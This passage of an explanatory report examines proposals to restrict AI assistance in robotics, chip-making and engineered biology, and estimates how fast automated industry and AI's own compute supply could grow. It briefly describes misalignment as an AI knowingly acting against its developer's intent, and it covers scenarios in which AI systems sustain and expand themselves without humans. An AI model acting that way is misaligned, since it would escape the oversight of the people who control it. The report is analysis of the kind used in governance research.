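# AI used to design and build robots, chips, chip-making equipment and engineered organisms as a category of misuse risk

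## What the category covers and how it differs from other misuse

Some proposals for governing advanced AI would restrict its use in the whole fields of building robots, designing AI chips and the machines that make them, and engineering organisms, even where nobody has asked for a weapon. AI developers already train their models to refuse a person who wants help turning a toxic chemical into something that will spread through a crowd. But a model will usually help someone who wants a lighter wrist joint for a factory robot, or a steadier mount for a mirror in a lithography machine, the tool that prints circuits onto chips. That person is almost certainly an engineer doing ordinary work. The proposals would put some control on the engineer's request as well, on the ground that better robots and chips, in large enough numbers, change what their owners can do.

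The category is a proposal, not established law or standard policy at AI companies, and its supporters have not settled on a name for it. This report uses "dangerous domain" to mean a field in which a rule would restrict AI assistance because of what the field's products make possible, whatever the individual user intends.

That last condition separates the idea from misuse in the ordinary sense, which is harm that results from a person or organisation directing an AI system to a harmful end, rather than from the system's own aims or errors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides the risks of advanced AI by who, if anyone, intends harm. It classes a risk as misuse when the user intends harm, as misalignment when the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and as a mistake when the system causes harm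 without realising it. The fourth category, structural risks, covers harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. The engineer with the wrist joint intends no harm, so it is fair to ask whether restricting that work has anything to do with misuse.

This difference matters because most of the defences that Shah and colleagues describe assume an adversary. Developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers that estimate how likely an exchange is to be harmful, and restrict users who repeatedly trigger the monitors. These measures do little when both the request and the person making it are innocent. Vetting can still help, because a developer can limit a dangerous capability to approved groups and uses, and a regulator could in principle limit a field of work in the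 same way.

A related term, dual use, refers to knowledge, tools or products that serve both ordinary and harmful ends. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example that, without monitoring, someone could use the technology that cures cancer to make bioweapons. But nearly everything useful is dual use to some degree (a spreadsheet can be used to plan a harvest or an invasion), so the term alone cannot distinguish these three fields from the rest of science and engineering. The proposals also have to claim that the products of these fields add general capacity, physical or computing, which its owner can later use for almost anything. A robot that can assemble gearboxes can probably assemble drones, and a data centre that serves a chatbot this year can train a more powerful model next year. Steel and electricity add general capacity too, so even this claim does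 not fully separate the three fields from others.

Outside AI, some rules already apply to a subject regardless of motive. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes the US Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps a list of regulated substances and a database of the organisations that handle them. Each organisation must disclose which substances it handles, who has access to them and how it secures them. Inspectors confirm the answers, and key staff undergo background checks. A vaccine researcher with good motives must still register. The comparison is limited because a list of named substances is much easier to apply than a word like "robotics".

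### How developers and official reports sort misuse

Standard lists of AI misuse cover quite different risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists four kinds of malicious use: AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. There is some evidence for each, though it is uneven. Cases of AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but data on how often they occur are poor. In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence for biology is more indirect. In 2025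 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

Other lists of misuse risks are similar. McKernon and colleagues (2024) list cyberattacks, weapons ranging from biological to nuclear, and damage to democracy through disinformation and manipulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives cyberattacks and bioterrorism as its examples of misuse.

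Each of these entries names a harmful act, such as breaking into a computer system or making a weapon, and a developer can write a rule against the act. Robots and chips do not appear among them. Bengio and colleagues mention robotics models only as one type of general-purpose AI, alongside language models and image generators. The entry closest to the worry about robots is what McKernon and colleagues call economic disruption, which covers the large-scale automation of jobs. But their list covers AI risks in general, and automation disrupts the economy without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues put effects on the labour market under systemic risks rather than malicious use.

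### Robots, chips and engineered organisms

A general-purpose robot can do many physical tasks and switch between them with new instructions or training, without a rebuild. An ordinary industrial robot, such as an arm bolted to the floor that welds the same seam all day, is far more limited. Newer AI models narrow the gap by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements, so an operator can describe a task that an engineer once had to program motion by motion. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describe a team of humanoid robots that worked in a factory of the Chinese electric-car maker Zeekr in March 2025. The robots, built by UBTech and running on a model based on DeepSeek R1, lifted boxes, assembled car parts and carried out quality checks. They were the first publicly known group of humanoids to do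 such varied work as a coordinated team in a complex industrial setting. A few months later, UBTech unveiled a robot that changes its own batteries, which could in principle let it work around the clock. These early cases give little idea of cost or reliability.

AI chips are processors built to do the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Their number and speed largely determine the world's supply of compute, the processing capacity available for AI. Forecasters measure a country's stock in "H100-equivalents", named after the Nvidia H100, one of these chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Alexander's blog, gives the H100's price as about $40,000, which is too expensive for a laptop component. A hobbyist can't easily match it by wiring together hundreds of small chips, because memory problems and delays in passing data between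 them make each one far less useful than its raw computing speed would suggest.

Companies such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China design chips. Many designers own no factory and send the finished layout to a fab, a factory that makes chips. TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China run fabs able to make AI chips. In a fab, chip-making equipment builds up the circuit layer by layer on a disc of silicon. Lithography machines project the pattern of each layer with light, and other machines deposit material, etch it away and check the result. The chips are then cut out, packaged with memory and installed by the thousand in data centres. Alexander describes the largest data centres as the size of small cities, drawing entire power plants' worth of electricity. Only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can produce them, so Alexander thinks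 the American and Chinese governments could take control of the supply of new ones without much difficulty.

Engineered biological research designs or alters organisms, viruses or biological molecules, rather than observing existing ones. A scientist who counts frogs, or who reads the genome of a soil bacterium as it occurs in nature, is observing. Drug makers are engineering when they give a microbe the gene for human insulin, which they have done for decades, and most work in this category is similarly ordinary. AI tools blur the line somewhat, because researchers can use the same model to study life and to engineer it. Bengio and colleagues count models of biological molecules, such as AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt them to many tasks. A model that learned to predict the shapes of proteins can also predict how proteins interact, and researchers can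 use it to design new molecules.

Biology fits the category less neatly than robots and chips do. Its most feared product, the biological weapon, is already on the standard lists of misuse. An altered microbe is also less obviously "capacity" than a robot is, although living things can copy themselves without a factory. Restricting the whole field would affect insulin makers as well as people trying to build weapons.

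### Where the idea appears

The wish to restrict fields of work, and not only harmful acts, comes largely from people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. Draft treaties to hold it off would limit the training of large AI models, and some would also limit research on better chips. Alexander argues that chips and algorithms improve every year, so a model that needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only university-grade hardware. A limit on training that doesn't account for better chips therefore becomes less effective over time.

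A much more detailed version is *AI 2040*, a scenario published on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the earlier *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. Its six authors call their "Plan A" primarily a recommendation, not a prediction, and the group announced it as the least bad plan it currently knew of. Among other measures, governments cap the growth of robot and compute production and confine AI-enabled industry to monitored special zones. The zones also bear on biology, since Alexander presents them as the plan's answer to people who would turn medical technology into weapons.

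The LessWrong review *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the advice in Plan A but expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, with important disputes over what counts as a robot. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, posted the day after the scenario, lists the same difficulty as an open problem. Anyone can compare chips by calculations per second, but robots have no natural measure of performance to cap.

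### What company policies cover now

Where AI companies' rules cover the three fields, they mostly cover biology, and they do so by naming weapons. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a third-party record of the terms that Anthropic's customers accept, records the weapons clause as of April 2026. The clause forbids specific acts: developing biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons or high-yield explosives, modifying them to evade detection or medical countermeasures, working on ways to deliver weapons, and getting around the controls on buying them or their precursors. It would cover a robot designed to kill, but not a better gripper for a warehouse robot, a faster chip or a hardier strain of wheat.

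Anthropic also sets thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger precautions. *Voluntary commitments* lists three: one for making chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes work, and one for automated research and development "in key domains such as AI development". The last is closest to the idea of a dangerous domain, because it concerns a field of work rather than a crime, and "such as" leaves room for other fields. But because it tests what a model can do, it doesn't define which questions are off limits for a chip designer.

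The frameworks that other large developers published in 2025 covered similar risks. The April version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Microsoft's February framework covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy. Google DeepMind's September revision of its Frontier Safety Framework had headings for the same four kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, and misalignment. All three frameworks dealt with biology as a source of weapons, and none had a heading for robots or chip design.

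One existing rule applies to whole fields of work whatever the customer intends, though not to the fields in this category. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* sets requirements for "high-risk" consumer-facing uses, including legal, financial and employment-related ones, because they affect public welfare and social equity. Any business that offers Claude, Anthropic's model, for such purposes, even an honest law firm, must add safeguards such as human oversight and a disclosure that AI is involved. Neither safeguard limits how much legal work the AI does, whereas the proposed caps on robots and compute are meant to control quantity.

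## Robots that build robots: how fast automated industry could grow

Supporters of a cap on robots care how many there are because robots could one day make more robots. Factories have never been able to produce their own workers. A car maker can order another welding line, but it still has to find people to run it, and a person takes about twenty years to reach working age. If machines could do that work, one factory's output could both equip and staff the next. The result might be rapid growth in physical output, which Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls an "industrial explosion".

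### How the loop would close

The loop can start without robots. AI takes over engineering work, such as designing parts (a lighter wrist joint, for example), laying out circuit boards, writing control software and planning production lines. This speeds up the development of better machines, but people still build and run them, so the size of the workforce still limits output.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides AI-driven industrial growth into three stages: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. It is a rough research note, and its authors warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

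With AI-directed labour, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system can watch the job and advise them in real time. Other systems would look for improvements across whole factories and coordinate large projects. Companies could in principle adopt this quickly, because it needs better software but no new machinery. Forethought estimates a one-time gain in physical output of about tenfold, the rounded product of three guesses. Bringing average workers up to the level of the best gives a factor of two, since studies within firms find that the best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the mean. Running every firm as well as the top firms gives a factor of three. Office workers taking up manual work once AI does their old jobs gives another factor of two. The first two guesses probably overlap, because good workers are part of what makes a top firm productive, and the third requires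 an enormous number of office workers to switch to manual work. Without the first and third factors, the gain is only threefold.

In autonomous robot factories, machines do all the physical labour that humans would otherwise do. They dig the ore, build the power plants and assemble more robots, so each round of production enlarges the workforce for the next. Forethought describes a large set of factories, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, that could together reproduce the whole set, though no single robot would copy itself. Many of the machines would look nothing like people, but humanoids might be common at first because existing workplaces suit human bodies.

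The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought thinks the doubling time would be about a year with today's machinery and unlimited AI direction. One of its two rough estimates starts from American manufacturers, who in 2022 produced about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital they used. If all that output had been new capital, their capital stock would have doubled in about two years. Forethought then assumes that superhuman management would make the capital two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to a year or less.

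The other route is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 of work a year, so one that cost $100,000 to make would earn that back in five months. Robots could not multiply that fast, because a new factory takes one to two years to build and rushing it costs more. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. Forethought gives this route less weight than the first. Both depend heavily on a productivity boost from AI management that nobody has measured, and the appendix containing them ends with a more cautious estimate of a "few years".

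Nanotechnology would mean very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Small things copy themselves faster: some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought uses the animals with brains as its guide and suggests that the limit on doubling time is days or weeks. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can double in days, but they are weak evidence about machines that could rebuild an economy, because they find their food ready-made and don't have to build industrial facilities such as steel mills.

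### The arithmetic of doubling

If a stock of N0 robots doubles every T years, then after t years it has grown to

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T).

At the recent doubling time of six years, the stock of robots roughly triples in ten years. It would grow 32-fold if it doubled every two years, 1,024-fold if it doubled every year and about a million-fold if it doubled every six months. A million robots that doubled every year would become about a billion in a decade. Small disagreements about the doubling time therefore lead to very different forecasts, since after ten years a stock that doubled every year would be 32 times as large as one that doubled every two years.

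T could also shrink as production grows, since manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), a personal post republished by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd assumes that costs fall 20% with each doubling of production, as happened with solar energy. He starts from about 10,000 humanoids a year at $100,000 each. On those figures, ten doublings would bring the price down to around $11,000.

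Forethought applies the same idea to growth rates. If robots become twice as easy to make, their number grows twice as fast. In the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. Computer chips need only a fifth of a doubling, while some chemicals need ten doublings. Forethought says it has no reliable data for robots and guesses one to five. If robot costs halve every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, nine doublings would take five and a quarter years instead of nine. If costs halve only every ten doublings, growth would barely speed up in the first decade.

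Ordinary bottlenecks would limit this growth long before the Earth's energy supply did. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power about 100 trillion humanoids, if each used as much energy as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoids ever made when its note came out, so reaching it would take about thirty doublings.

### Getting a doubling time from industry accounts

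Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes a far more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), an article in AI Frontiers. Binder assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Binder also assumes that AGI could operate robots and that technology otherwise stays fixed.

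The calculation uses government input-output tables. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the answers to compile tables covering about 400 industries. These might show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into smelting aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

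An invented example shows how to get a growth rate from such tables. Suppose an economy's only product is a machine that makes machines. Each machine produces 0.8 of a new one per year, while a tenth of the stock wears out. If the owners put every new machine to work, the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about one year. In today's economy the owners would soon run out of people to operate the machines. Binder thinks this is the main reason Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital. Once machines can do the operators' jobs too, it makes sense to reinvest far more.

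A real economy has hundreds of products that depend on one another. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which they can all grow together. The condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the output that industries use up in making other things, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces equipment that has worn out. B records how much equipment a unit of yearly output requires, so gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The equation leaves out consumption and trade. In practice only one value of g balances it with positive output everywhere, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by g.

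Labour enters this calculation as one more thing to manufacture. Each industry buys robots and computing in proportion to the wages it now pays. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. Binder's longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the costs and delays one at a time. Its growth rates correspond to these doubling times:

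| Assumptions, each added to those above | Factories at current hours | Factories staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining gets harder and industry replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Building and installation take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

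Consumption affects the growth rate most, and it depends on human choices that industrial data can't predict. Binder expects owners to reinvest most of their output because countries and companies that reinvested less would fall behind. Even if owners reinvested only half, the economy would double every 20 months by the article's estimate.

The article also plays down the cost of robots and chips, arguing that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth. But in the technical series, tenfold costs for both robot bodies and computing lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at current factory hours, which reduces growth over a decade from about 320-fold to 27-fold. Either would be extraordinary by historical standards, but the slower growth would give a regulator much more time to react.

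The growth would not begin at full speed either. An economy built to grow as fast as possible would devote about 20% of its output to construction and 17% to machinery, compared with roughly 5% and 1% in the United States today. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift from today's economy to that one, using energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. With plausible building times and reinvestment rates, energy output in the model first doubles in four to five years, then doubles again in roughly half that time. The number of robots grows from almost nothing to tens of millions in the first few years.

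The estimates so far are based on today's production methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines what would happen if labour became cheap and factories stopped economising on it. A 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers but uses less machinery per ton would then be more economical than a 2017 mill that employs five. Changes like this, along with removing offices and other things that only human staff need, reduce the estimated doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder is most confident about removing offices and less confident about how far cheap labour could replace machinery.

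There is little support for anything faster. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* includes a case for weekly doubling times. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that a stripped-down solar power system, built to last one year instead of twenty-five, could supply the energy to copy itself and its factories in roughly ten days to a month. This estimate covers only energy and relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder concedes that robots and chips need longer supply chains and might slow everything else down.

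### What AI can design and what robots can do

AI is already useful for the engineering work at the start of the loop, but designs that look right often fail to work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI says the model can lay out a printed circuit board in KiCad, a program for designing electronics. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the best model yet at operating a computer, which is how engineers do much of their work.

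Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether AI-generated designs work. *EDA Bench* gives AI agents 35 tasks in which they reconstruct circuit boards from public hardware projects in KiCad. An agent can produce a valid file and a plausible-looking board that doesn't behave electrically as the design requires. For mechanical parts, *CAD-bench* sets 17 tasks that range from simple solids to screw threads and working gear trains. It measures the results and simulates how they move, and the systems it tested had considerable room for improvement. *CADEngBench* is closer to an engineer's daily work because it also tests whether a design remains sound when its dimensions change, bears its load and joins properly to other parts. Models struggled with edits that affect function and with precise assembly. All three came out before GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what the newest models can do. They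 also cover only boards, parts and small assemblies, which are much simpler than a complete robot.

The best recent evidence on robot control comes from Figure, a Californian robot maker, which tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that the robots had never seen, on chores such as folding towels and making beds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Employers would not accept such a high failure rate from a human worker. But the robot bodies were presumably the same in both cases, in which case the sixfold improvement would be due to better training alone.

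Meanwhile, companies are building the factories. UBTech, whose humanoids worked as a team in a Zeekr car plant in 2025, opened a plant in the Chinese city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. UBTech aims to make more than 10,000 walking and wheeled robots a year there, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Owens's *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026) reports that Tesla has started making its Optimus humanoid in the state and could ship to customers in 2027. Companies that use the robots have smaller plans. The logistics company GXO intends to put up to 1,000 Apptronik humanoids into its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

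Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year to that point, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Robots that greet visitors don't help build more robots, so these figures are evidence that manufacturing capacity is growing, not that robots have begun to expand their own production.

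### Where the growth could stall

Binder's result depends above all on the assumption that machines can do every job that production requires. An Effective Altruism Forum post sharing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, includes the objection that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder partly concedes it in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder writes that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. They may be right, Binder says, but that is a claim about technology rather than economics.

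Past automation is poor evidence for either fast or slow growth in automated industry. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that firms automate a task when machines and workers cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. The growth Binder describes would instead come from a workforce that owners can multiply at will, which no economy has yet had.

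#### Slow rollouts and repairs

Working robots have often spread slowly. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee recalls visiting Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company is far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that reliability problems, repair costs and thin profits have slowed their spread. Waymo's driverless cars work too, but replacing most taxis will take years of factory building and regulatory approval. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot that matches a person and a fleet of 100 million or more.

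Binder answers that slow adoption delays the explosion but can't prevent it. A few years of rollout hardly matter compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. AI workers might also spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like a new kind of vehicle, because they could fit into existing jobs. Binder's answer is fair as a claim about the eventual growth rate, but a ten-year delay would matter a lot to anyone negotiating a limit on robots.

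Maintenance is a harder problem, because it could invalidate the calculation. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. Binder's robot needs six weeks of continuous work to earn back its price. If the repair cost nearly as much as a new robot, the robot would never earn back its price, and a larger fleet would lose more money. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists sustained uptime as one of four hurdles for humanoids, along with lower cost, greater dexterity, and safety without fences. The one-year estimate depends on robots being cheap and durable, which neither the Helix trials nor the shipment figures test.

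Lee also doubts that robot hands can match human ones, which have dense touch sensors and very fine control. Binder points out that people have done skilled work through crude machinery for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks that control software limits today's humanoids more than their bodies do. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though existing machines might first need larger knobs.

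#### The last few tasks

A small amount of remaining human work could also limit growth. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, so production can grow twentyfold before workers run short. If production doubles every year, that would take a little over four years, by which time engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks.

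The calculation holds only if the freed workers can get to where the tasks are and know how to do them. In one of Lee's examples, a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the job that its robots can't do, and that person has to be in Chile. Lee's other examples include jobs that involve climbing telephone poles or moving through crawl spaces, which are scattered across the world. Much practical knowledge is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects companies to train AI on such knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and expects more capable systems to do an unfamiliar job badly at first and then learn by trial and error.

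But trial and error in the physical world is slow. Machines wear out, materials have to arrive, and data on physical tasks cost far more to collect than text. Binder's one-year figure doesn't depend on new research once capable robots exist, so slow experiments would mainly postpone the start. They would also slow growth itself if each new factory needed a long period of adjustment. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-year delay before new buildings become productive lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 17, even with factories running around the clock.

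#### Components and factories

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research group Epoch AI start from parts lists and construction times instead of economic tables. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but they don't trust the trend because it started from a tiny base and the robots were mostly for research and marketing. They ask how quickly output could rise if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work, with human managers and workers still in charge.

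The tightest limit on humanoid robot production is the supply of precision reducers, and most other components would not hold production back. These gear units turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint, and each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If every reducer now made went into humanoids, the world could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Makers could expand supply, since reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip manufacturing. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

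Past industrial expansions give some idea of how fast robot production could grow. American production of fighter planes grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a full industry, even with wartime funding and urgency. If demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These figures depend mostly on how fast reducer production expands. They don't account for robots helping to build robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to shorten the timeline after the first few waves.

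*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the Epoch figures as a check on its own, since its model passes 20 million robots in use around the fourth year. The comparison offers some reassurance about the early ramp-up but can't confirm the later growth, which Epoch did not model. Tables of 400 industries can also hide a scarce component inside a broad category. When a reader of the paper suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, Binder was sceptical but allowed that a larger sector in the tables might conceal the problem. The next section covers the constraints specific to chip production.

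#### Raw materials and energy

Minerals seem to limit growth less than one might expect. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so even a large rise in its cost has little effect on overall growth. In the model, if iron and most other metal ores took twice as much equipment to extract, the doubling time would hardly change. Precious metals may be an exception. Electronics use gold, and a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting the world's present supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. The 2017 tables group precious metals with iron ore, so they would not show such a shortage.

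Energy matters more. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would badly damage the climate. Binder finds that switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. The solar case in the technical series includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough, so a solar economy might grow even more slowly until storage gets cheaper.

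#### When it might start

Cotra and Lee disagree far more about the date than about the mechanism. They ask when AI systems, with their robots, mines and factories, could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. This is a stricter test than fast industrial growth, which could begin while people still do some of the work. Cotra thinks this self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a middle guess of fifty years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

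They largely agree that the things to watch are the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids made, and the cost of buying and repairing the robots. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, as a sign of having been wrong. The rise in shipments during 2026 is a small step in that direction, but a robot used in a theme park doesn't need to be cheap to repair or good at assembling other robots.

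## Chips and chip-making equipment: how AI could expand its own computing supply

An economy of robots would need an enormous number of chips, in the machines and in the data centres directing them. Chips also affect AI more directly than gearboxes or steel do, because an AI model that helps engineers design better chips or produce more of them is in effect enlarging AI's own supply of compute. OpenAI (2026) described a commercial version of this loop in June, when it announced its first chip with the semiconductor company Broadcom. In OpenAI's account, efficient infrastructure leads to more capable models, better products and more revenue, which the company can spend on more infrastructure.

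### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) distinguishes three main loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI systems write better training algorithms, produce better data and find better ways to use existing models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, so the same factories produce more powerful chips. In the chip production loop, robots increase the number of chips by building and running additional factories and doing the mining and transport that supply them.

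The delays vary widely. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and some improvements made after training take much less. A fab can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but a few thousand better chips make little difference to the world's supply. Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many new chips as already exist would take a year, based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled about every 12 months. New manufacturing techniques need further months of work inside the fabs. The production loop is slowest, because a new fab takes years to build.

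| Loop | What improves | Main delay | Chance of accelerating on its own | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and methods | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | Trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Power of each chip | Many months to refit fabs and print a new stock | About 65% | Million-fold |
| Chip production | Number of chips | Years to build fabs | About 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

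These probabilities don't account for regulation or war, and Davidson and colleagues call them very rough. The estimates of room to grow are even rougher. The paper's summary gives a figure for software that is ten times the one in the main text.

A developer can test a new training algorithm on chips it already owns, but a new chip design adds no compute until a fab has made it, and a new idea about etching has to be tested by etching something. AI could in principle do all the thinking in the chip technology loop, but the experiments would still be physical. Much of the knowledge also passes through apprenticeship inside companies that don't develop AI, which leaves little data to train on. The production loop also needs robots that can build and maintain things, which brings in all the difficulties described in the previous section. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect AI to take over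 software research first, then chip technology, then production.

Whether a loop speeds up or slows down depends on its returns, meaning how many times its output doubles when the total research ever done doubles. For software, the paper's central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers rises in step with efficiency. At 1.2, doubling total research makes AI 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient. The next doubling of research requires twice as much work, but with 2.3 times as many researchers it takes only 87% as long. At 0.4, each doubling would take about 50% longer than the last.

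Chips have a better record. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold. Computing power therefore doubled about 20 times while investment doubled about 4 times, a ratio of nearly five to one. The article gives this as a fivefold increase per doubling of investment, but five doublings would be a 32-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues use the same ratio and expect it to fall. The historical figure includes spending on laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and they estimate that the current type of chip can improve only about 100-fold more before it reaches physical limits.

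Money could drive the hardware loops too. 80,000 Hours estimates that running an AI chip costs about $2 an hour and suggests that a chip able to do a knowledge worker's job could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Investors would then put trillions into chip production. The article also notes that leading AI companies have been increasing their compute by a factor of 3 to 4 each year and their revenue by a factor of 4 to 5. That fits the theory, but the companies' software improved over the same years, so compute can't explain all of the revenue growth. People who think hardware will be the most important factor generally expect the acceleration to take 5 to 20 years, not months.

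### What AI does along the production chain

#### Design software and chip design

A new leading-edge chip takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months and well over $400 million to bring to market, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Engineers write code that describes the circuit, test it in simulation, and use design software to turn it into a layout of shapes on silicon. They then send the layout to a fab, a step called tape-out. Because one tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, testing often takes more than half the budget.

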